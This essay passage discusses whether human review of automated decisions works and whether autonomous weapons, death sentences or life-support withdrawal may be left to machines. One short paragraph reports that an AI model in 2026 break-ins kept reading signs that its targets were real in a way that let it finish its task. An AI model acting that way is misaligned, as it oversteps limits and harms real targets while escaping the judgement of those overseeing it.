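
### Does human review do what it promises?

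Even a narrow right is worth little if the human reviewer does nothing useful. Green examined 41 policies from around the world that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen require that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He found little evidence to support any of these approaches.

An agency can easily avoid restrictions on solely automated decisions by having somebody approve each result without reading it. A right to ask for review afterwards puts the burden on people who may not know they have it, and the harm may be done before anyone answers. Officials who can overrule a program tend to follow it when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. Human involvement usually counts as "meaningful" only if reviewers understand the program and consider everything relevant, but in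 several experiments explanations made people trust a program more even when it was mistaken. Training makes people less likely to defer to machines, but doesn't eliminate the habit.

Green thinks the deeper trouble is that it makes little sense for an agency to buy a program because it predicts better than its staff, and then ask the same staff to catch the program's mistakes. He finds a similar contradiction in *Loomis*, where the court upheld the sentence because the judge would have passed the same one without the score. Scores can't improve sentences without changing some of them, so there is no point in using scores if they may only confirm what judges would have done anyway.

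He also argues that oversight does harm by making bad programs look safe and turning staff into the moral crumple zone. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. Yet the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would require agencies to justify a program in writing before using it, with evidence that any human oversight they propose works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the program without approval. This seems right, but it would not have helped Taylor once the housing office had refused her.

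The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, is somewhat more hopeful. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) draws on earlier research to list four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the decision, the freedom to overrule it, and the intention to protect the people it affects.

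Its examples show how easily each can fail. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, each offered different help. Advisers could change a person's group, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a program compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but they had targets for how many to send, and many notices went out without a proper review.

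Good intentions may be the hardest condition to meet. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with advice from an AI. One AI was designed to reduce bias and another was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the unfair advice, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

The official who helped Taylor seems to have met all four conditions, since she could hardly have helped otherwise. But a right that depends on finding such an official depends on luck. An office that wanted to honour the right would have to give its staff time, access to records and protection from managers who dislike reversals. The expense is a reason to reserve the right for serious decisions.

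### Review that fades away

A pilot in Utah takes a different approach, reducing human review as the system builds up a record. Since October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has issued new acne prescriptions there without a doctor's visit, Becker's Hospital Review reported. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample.

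Patient 50 therefore gets a decision that a human has approved. Patient 300 gets a machine's decision, which a human may not check until after treatment has started. A human may never look at Patient 900's case. The early patients have no greater claim to a doctor's attention than the later ones, so the review must be there to test whether the system works, not because each patient is owed it. That purpose is much closer to Huq's case for a well-calibrated machine than to Article 22.

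How much the physicians can learn depends on how many cases they review. If they see no serious mistakes in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 cases without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne creams, where most mistakes are mild and a patient who gets a rash can see a doctor, but not for a drug that can kill, or for jail, where wrongful detentions stay hidden. The weekly sample also has to be large enough for the physicians to notice if the system gets worse.

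This arrangement is hard to object to for acne, because patients choose to use it, nobody is judging them, and many would rather not discuss their skin with a stranger. But a court that copied it would use its first hundred defendants as a test and let the result determine how the remaining cases were handled.

### What people want, and why it doesn't settle the matter

In nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and war, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018) found that many people dislike machines making moral decisions. The dislike persisted even when the machine's decision turned out well, and it seemed to come from a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. People objected less when the machine only advised a human.

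In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked participants to read about legal cases decided by a human or an AI judge and rate how fair the procedure was. Participants considered the human fairer, other things being equal. But the gap narrowed when the AI held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand, and in some comparisons it disappeared. The human's advantage also had more to do with how accurate and thorough people expected the decision to be than with anything distinctively human. If that is typical, much of the public demand for a human judge is a demand for accurate and thorough decisions.

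Both studies are older than the current language models. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 71% of American adults opposed letting AI make the final decision about whom to hire, and 7% favoured it. The same year, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about six in ten British adults would be more comfortable with AI if there were clear procedures for appealing to a human. In the 2026 experiments on empathy, most participants still chose a human's reply, although they rated the AI's replies higher. People may have become more used to AI, but these results give no sign that they have stopped caring whether they are dealing with a human.

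None of this shows whether people are owed a human decision. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a program that was very good at finding dangerous water pipes, because residents wanted people to choose where to dig. The method that replaced it found far fewer of them. The residents had reasons to distrust their officials, but their preference did not make the worse method right for a family whose dangerous pipe stayed in the ground.

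People's acceptance of a procedure can also make it seem fairer than it is. People get used to bad treatment, particularly if they have never known anything better, and a majority may accept a procedure that mainly threatens others. Few of the people who answer a survey about automated bail will ever need bail. A company could also raise its program's fairness ratings by giving it a warmer voice, without changing any of its decisions.

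Attitudes still matter in some ways. Some research suggests, and other research disputes, that defendants are more likely to obey a court that they think heard them fairly. If they are, hearings have a practical benefit. And if a legislature votes to let a program decide some kind of case, after an open debate that included the people most affected, the program's decisions have an authority that no opinion poll could give them. Even then, a defendant could object that the majority had no right to waive his hearing for him.

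## Should a machine ever decide to kill?

Soldiers do not get a hearing before the enemy shoots at them, whether a person or a machine does the shooting. The right to be heard, which supports much of the case for human judges, is therefore no reason to keep machines from killing in battle. If machines should not be allowed to decide to kill, however accurate they become, there must be another reason.

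An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human approval. Suppose an army officer approves a six-hour patrol in which an armed drone will destroy enemy military vehicles on a valley road. In the fourth hour, without any human choosing the target, the drone detects a truck, classifies it as military and destroys it, killing two people.

For decades, warships have carried guns that can track and shoot down incoming missiles automatically. Few people object to them, because a missile has nobody inside it. The dispute is mainly about weapons that target people.

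### Arkin's hypothesis

The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the best-known case for such weapons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, which proposes that robots could eventually behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car speeding towards him has seconds to decide whether it carries a bomb or a frightened family, and he may die if he waits. Arkin points out that a robot need not protect itself, so its commander can let it wait. It may also have better sensors than a person, including radar that works through walls, and its designers can leave out the anger and fear that cloud soldiers' judgement.

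*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* stresses that Arkin compares robots with the average soldier, not a perfect one. His main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating non-combatants. Mistreatment included needlessly damaging property, so we can learn little from this figure about how often soldiers kill unlawfully, and a robot that avoided such damage might still shoot the wrong person.

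The same defence of Arkin cites Kunduz, in Afghanistan, where an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in 2015. The crew had mistaken it for a building that the Taliban had seized. A weapon that checked every target against a list of protected sites might not have fired. But an air force could install that check on an aircraft with a human crew. So the example supports letting a machine stop an attack, which is a much smaller step than letting it start one.

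Critics often object that autonomous weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Wood (2025) replies that the legal principle of distinction, which forbids attacks on civilians, regulates how people use weapons, not the weapons themselves. The same drone might be lawful over a desert road that only an army uses and unlawful over a market. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, a leading critic of these weapons, partly agrees. In *Robots and respect*, he thinks that using them against infantry in cities is unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future, but that the usual criticisms don't rule out restricted roles against particular kinds of target.

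To test Arkin's hypothesis, researchers would have to compare soldiers and machines on similar missions under the same rules, and count the unlawful killings by each. If soldiers wrongly killed someone in 2% of engagements and machines did so in 1%, a study would have to cover about 2,300 engagements by each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Somebody would also have to establish who the dead were, often in territory the attacking army does not hold. If the army relies on the weapon's own classifications to record who was an enemy, the weapon will appear to make no mistakes.

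As of late 2026, no public study seems to have made this comparison. Arkin's argument still rests on expected advances in technology and on evidence that soldiers behave badly, not on measurements of how autonomous weapons behave.

Removing fear may not remove the errors we associate with it. In the break-ins that Anthropic investigated in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 was in no danger, yet it kept interpreting signs that its targets were real in a way that let it finish its task. A weapon trained to complete missions might interpret a white flag in the same way.

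The destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988 shows how hard it is to separate human error from machine error. The crew of the American warship *Vincennes*, which carried an automated defence system called Aegis, mistook the plane for an attacker and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's data showed the plane climbing, while some crew members reported that it was descending. This supports Arkin's view, because frightened people misread correct data. But the crews of two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they did not challenge the *Vincennes* because they assumed that Aegis gave its crew better information.

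### Can a commander answer for the deaths?

Sparrow's 2007 article *Killer Robots* applies the responsibility gap to war. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, set out his argument roughly like this:

1. We may wage war only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the enemy deaths we cause.
2. We cannot justly hold the programmers or the commanding officer responsible for the deaths an autonomous weapon causes.
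3. We cannot justly hold the weapon responsible either.
4. There are no other plausible candidates.
5. So we may not wage war with autonomous weapons.

Sparrow has in mind a robot that functions almost exactly like a human agent but is not a full moral agent. A simpler weapon would leave the officer with more control, and a more advanced one might be responsible for itself. The argument therefore applies best to machines between these extremes.

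The usual reply is that the officer who sends the weapon is responsible for what it does. Suppose tests show that a drone wrongly strikes a civilian vehicle once in every fifty attacks. An officer who expects it to make a hundred attacks has accepted about two such mistakes, even though she can't know which vehicles it will hit. Officers already make decisions like this with ordinary weapons. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies* (Pfaff, 2020) notes that those weapons also malfunction and kill people unjustly. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that autonomous weapons malfunction but do not commit war crimes.

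This reply works when the officer knows the drone's error rate. It works less well if the drone does something that nobody had reason to expect from its tests, such as attacking ambulances because their radios resemble an army's. Blaming the officer would then be unfair, as it would be if one of her soldiers murdered somebody without warning, although in that case the soldier could be blamed.

An army could deal with much of this by refusing to deploy weapons whose errors it cannot estimate. That rule would be demanding and might exclude most learning systems from crowded places. The exclusion need not be permanent, because better testing could satisfy the rule.

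Sparrow's first premise is also doubtful. If a missile veers off course because of a flaw no inspection could have found, and it kills an enemy soldier, perhaps nobody is responsible for that death. It would be strange to conclude that the army had no right to fight. Two of the philosophers in Skerker's group had earlier asked why it would matter that nobody could be blamed for a weapon's mistakes if it never made any. Sparrow now answers that having nobody responsible shows disrespect for the people the weapon kills, whether or not it kills them by mistake.

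### Judgement without written rules

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, wanted an objection that better technology could never remove. They offered two. The first is simple:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can write moral judgement down as a complete set of rules.
2. People cannot do this.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

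Purves and colleagues focus mainly on the second premise. They draw on the philosopher John McDowell, who thought, like Aristotle, that any moral code will sometimes seem wrong when applied mechanically. A rule that lets the drone fire on anyone carrying a rifle will also let it fire on a boy bringing his father's rifle home from a field. If an exception is added for children, it will protect a fifteen-year-old who is about to shoot. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement relies on general principles at all.

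The first premise is now the weaker one. Danaher's *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a commentary on the paper, objects that a machine can learn from many examples without being given a list of moral principles. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* similarly considers it outdated to think that robots can only follow rules written in advance. The point is now hard to deny because language models can identify moral considerations that nobody wrote out for them.

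McDowell meant rules that a person could state and apply, and the billions of numbers in a trained model are not rules of that kind. A defender of the premise could reply that the model is still a program, so its rules exist somewhere among those numbers. But if any physical process that follows regular laws counts as following rules, a soldier's brain may count too, and the argument would show that soldiers cannot exercise moral judgement either.

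So learning systems weaken the first argument, though they don't show that any existing weapon has moral judgement. Learning to recognise trucks from photographs doesn't teach a program when it is wrong to destroy one. Learning also makes a weapon harder to check. An officer can read a written rule about rifles and notice that it doesn't account for the boy, but she may discover a learned rule only after the drone has acted on it.

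### The soldier with bad motives

The second argument would apply even to a machine that made all the right choices. Purves and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake. The drone makes an empirical mistake if it takes a bus for a troop carrier, a moral mistake if it identifies everything correctly but wrongly judges that destroying a truck is worth the deaths of ten villagers beside it, and a practical mistake if it makes the right decision but fires two seconds late.

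They accept that machines may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who selects the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. Over a hundred attacks, using the soldier instead of the machine would mean fifteen more wrong targets.

Purves and colleagues answer that making the right choice is not enough. In the just war tradition, which goes back to Augustine and Aquinas, soldiers should also kill only for the right reasons. To act for a reason, an agent needs beliefs and desires, or at least an attitude of treating a fact as a reason. They think machines lack all of these, so a machine could destroy a truck that was about to attack a town, but not for that reason.

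They support this with the example of a racist who has always wanted to kill members of a certain ethnic group. His country is invaded by an army drawn mostly from that group, so he enlists. He attacks only lawful targets and never uses excessive force, but he kills each enemy soldier out of hatred. Most people think there is something wrong with what he does, even though a decent soldier in his place would have fired the same shots.

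However, the racist has a bad motive, while a machine has none. Skerker and colleagues, who include two of the paper's three authors, acknowledge that a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, replacing them with machines would remove a wrong.

A second example, a sociopath, is more like the machine. He doesn't enjoy hurting people, but he never sees the fact that an act would hurt someone as a reason not to do it. He too obeys the laws of war. Purves and colleagues think we should still be uneasy about sending him to fight, and more uneasy about recruiting an army of such people.

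Much of that unease may come from doubting that he will keep obeying the rules. We are supposed to assume that he will, but it is hard to feel sure of that when imagining someone who cares about nobody. If we could be sure, and he would kill fewer civilians than anyone else available, many people would send him.

It is also unclear whose reasons matter. People accept that a bomb has no reasons because the person who drops it does. The officer who sent the drone may have wanted to protect the town, and if only military trucks use that road, her reason seems to apply to each truck the drone destroys. If she had told it to "defend the valley" and left it to work out what that required, she could not say why it killed a particular person. The objection is therefore stronger the more a commander leaves to the machine, much as Alrawashdeh trusted computers less with original decisions than with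 derivative ones.

A machine's ability to learn refutes the first argument but not this one, because a system can learn to make the right choices without caring about them. Skerker and colleagues say that beliefs and desires probably require phenomenal consciousness, but Semler denies that they do. For a program that sorts images, the argument holds on either Véliz's view or Semler's. For a future system that recognised a surrender and held its fire because of it, reliably and in unfamiliar cases, the argument would hold only if Véliz is right that nothing matters to a being that cannot feel.

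Even if it succeeds, the argument doesn't support an absolute ban. Purves and colleagues call their objection *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against using the weapon but other considerations can outweigh it. They discuss a landmine that could distinguish soldiers from children. Their objection applies to this mine because it would choose whom to kill without the right reasons, but not to an ordinary mine, which doesn't choose its victims. Yet they accept that sparing the children would be a moral improvement. Danaher's machine, with fifteen fewer wrong targets, might be an improvement for the same reason.

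### Does a missile show more respect?

Some critics think that death by machine violates human dignity. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful executions, argued in 2013 that machines that lack morality and mortality should not have the power of life and death over people. Peter Asaro argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that nobody may delegate the authority to kill to an automated process, because a person has to judge whether each killing is justified.

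An obvious objection is that much ordinary killing in war involves no such judgement. A conscript who fires a mortar at map coordinates never sees the people he kills, and may not be thinking about them. A cruise missile cannot respect its victims. If these ways of killing are acceptable, it is hard to see what more a soldier loses when an autonomous weapon kills him.

Skerker and colleagues try to explain the difference. When people enlist, they give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules, and the enemy does the same in return, so each side has permission to attack the other. On this view, only a being that can have duties and understand the value of human life can receive that permission. A gun doesn't need it, because the soldier who fires the gun does the targeting. An autonomous weapon does its own targeting, so the officer who sends it has handed her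 permission to something that cannot hold it. They compare her to an accountant, who may read a client's financial records but may not pass them to another firm.

The comparison is less helpful than they suppose, because an accountant may usually put those records through tax software. They need to say whether the drone is more like the other firm or the software.

They also base their account on volunteers and leave out the argument for conscripts. This omission is serious because a conscript did not choose to give up anything. If his government could give up his right on his behalf, it could perhaps also agree to let machines attack him.

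Sparrow thinks that waging war justly requires some relationship between the people who attack and the people they kill, and that using a robot would treat the enemy like vermin. Skerker and colleagues reply that a robot seems able to break the relationship between an officer and her victim only if the robot is itself a full moral agent, in which case it could respect the victim. They add that poison gas and similar weapons are evil because they cause needless suffering, which an autonomous weapon does not have to cause.

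Sparrow allows that if the robot is only the officer's means of killing, whether its use shows disrespect is a matter of convention. Disrespect that depends on convention is still real. Customs for treating the dead vary from place to place, for example, but an army that knowingly breaks the local custom insults the families. If most people regard death by robot as degrading, an army has some reason not to inflict it. That reason would weaken if people stopped seeing it that way, and it seems unlikely to outweigh many civilian lives.

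Another loss, which has less to do with the victim's status, is the chance that a soldier will refuse to kill. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object to autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than people do. One reason to agree is that the rules permit killings a decent person might refuse to carry out. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a clear shot at an enemy soldier running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. He didn't fire, because a man in that state seemed to him a fellow creature and not a "Fascist". The laws of war would have allowed the shot, and a machine that applied them perfectly would probably have taken it.

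A soldier's choice to spare someone resembles a judge's mercy, and it may be just as arbitrary. Commanders could also program a weapon to be more restrained than the law requires, but they would have to anticipate cases like that of the man with the trousers.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. On November 21, 2026, its 128 member states ended a review conference without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers was enough to block negotiations.

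The states instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

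The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the campaign for a binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though JURIST describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

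Russia's position is partly right, since existing law already forbids attacks on civilians, whatever weapon an army uses. But that law does not settle how much a commander must know about a target before a machine strikes it. The ICRC wants rules that preserve "meaningful human control", and the drone example shows why the wording of those rules matters. The officer who approved a six-hour patrol of one road had some control. A treaty could require her to approve each truck as a target, or it could limit the area, the length of the patrol and the kinds of target. The second option would be easier to defend if the objection depends on how much she leaves to the machine.

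A treaty could also be justified without claiming that it is always wrong for machines to kill. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be a reasonable precaution until somebody tests Arkin's hypothesis, and the ban's supporters could agree to review it if the evidence changed.

### Execution and life support

A state would have a weaker excuse for letting a program pass death sentences than an army has for letting one kill in battle. The prisoner is already locked up, so nobody has to decide within seconds. Opposing soldiers each gain a right to attack the other, but a prisoner gains no right to attack the court. Most of Arkin's reasons therefore do not apply. Accuracy would still matter, since a program might detect that a prisoner is innocent, but as in Kunduz, that is a reason to let the program stop an execution, not order one.

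The argument about reasons is stronger for death sentences than for killing in war. A soldier may kill an enemy he admires, because lawful killing in war does not depend on the enemy deserving to die, whereas a death sentence is supposed to express a judgement that the prisoner deserves it. If a program cannot make that judgement for moral reasons, its sentence lacks its intended justification. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* adds that a defendant who faces a machine has little chance to appeal to the sensibilities that might lead a human judge to look beyond the letter of the law. Many people think humans should not pass death sentences either, and these arguments do not show that they are wrong.

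Withdrawing life support is different, because the patient is not an enemy and nobody is condemning her. If she can no longer speak, the main question is usually what she would have wanted, and a program might predict the answer better than her relatives could. *Technological Moral Proxies and the Ethical Limits of Automating Decision-Making* compares machines that make ethical decisions for their users with the people who make medical decisions for patients who can't. It warns that such machines can be unacceptably paternalistic.

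Unlike the soldiers in the truck, a patient can also choose the program in advance. Suppose she writes that she trusts it more than her quarrelling children and wants doctors to follow its prediction. The doctors would then be acting on her wishes, and it is hard to see how her dignity would require them to ignore what she wrote. The program's lack of moral reasons would matter little, because she supplied the reasons herself.

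Without such instructions, a program could still predict her wishes from what similar patients chose, but her doctors and family would have to decide whether the prediction is a good enough reason to let her die.
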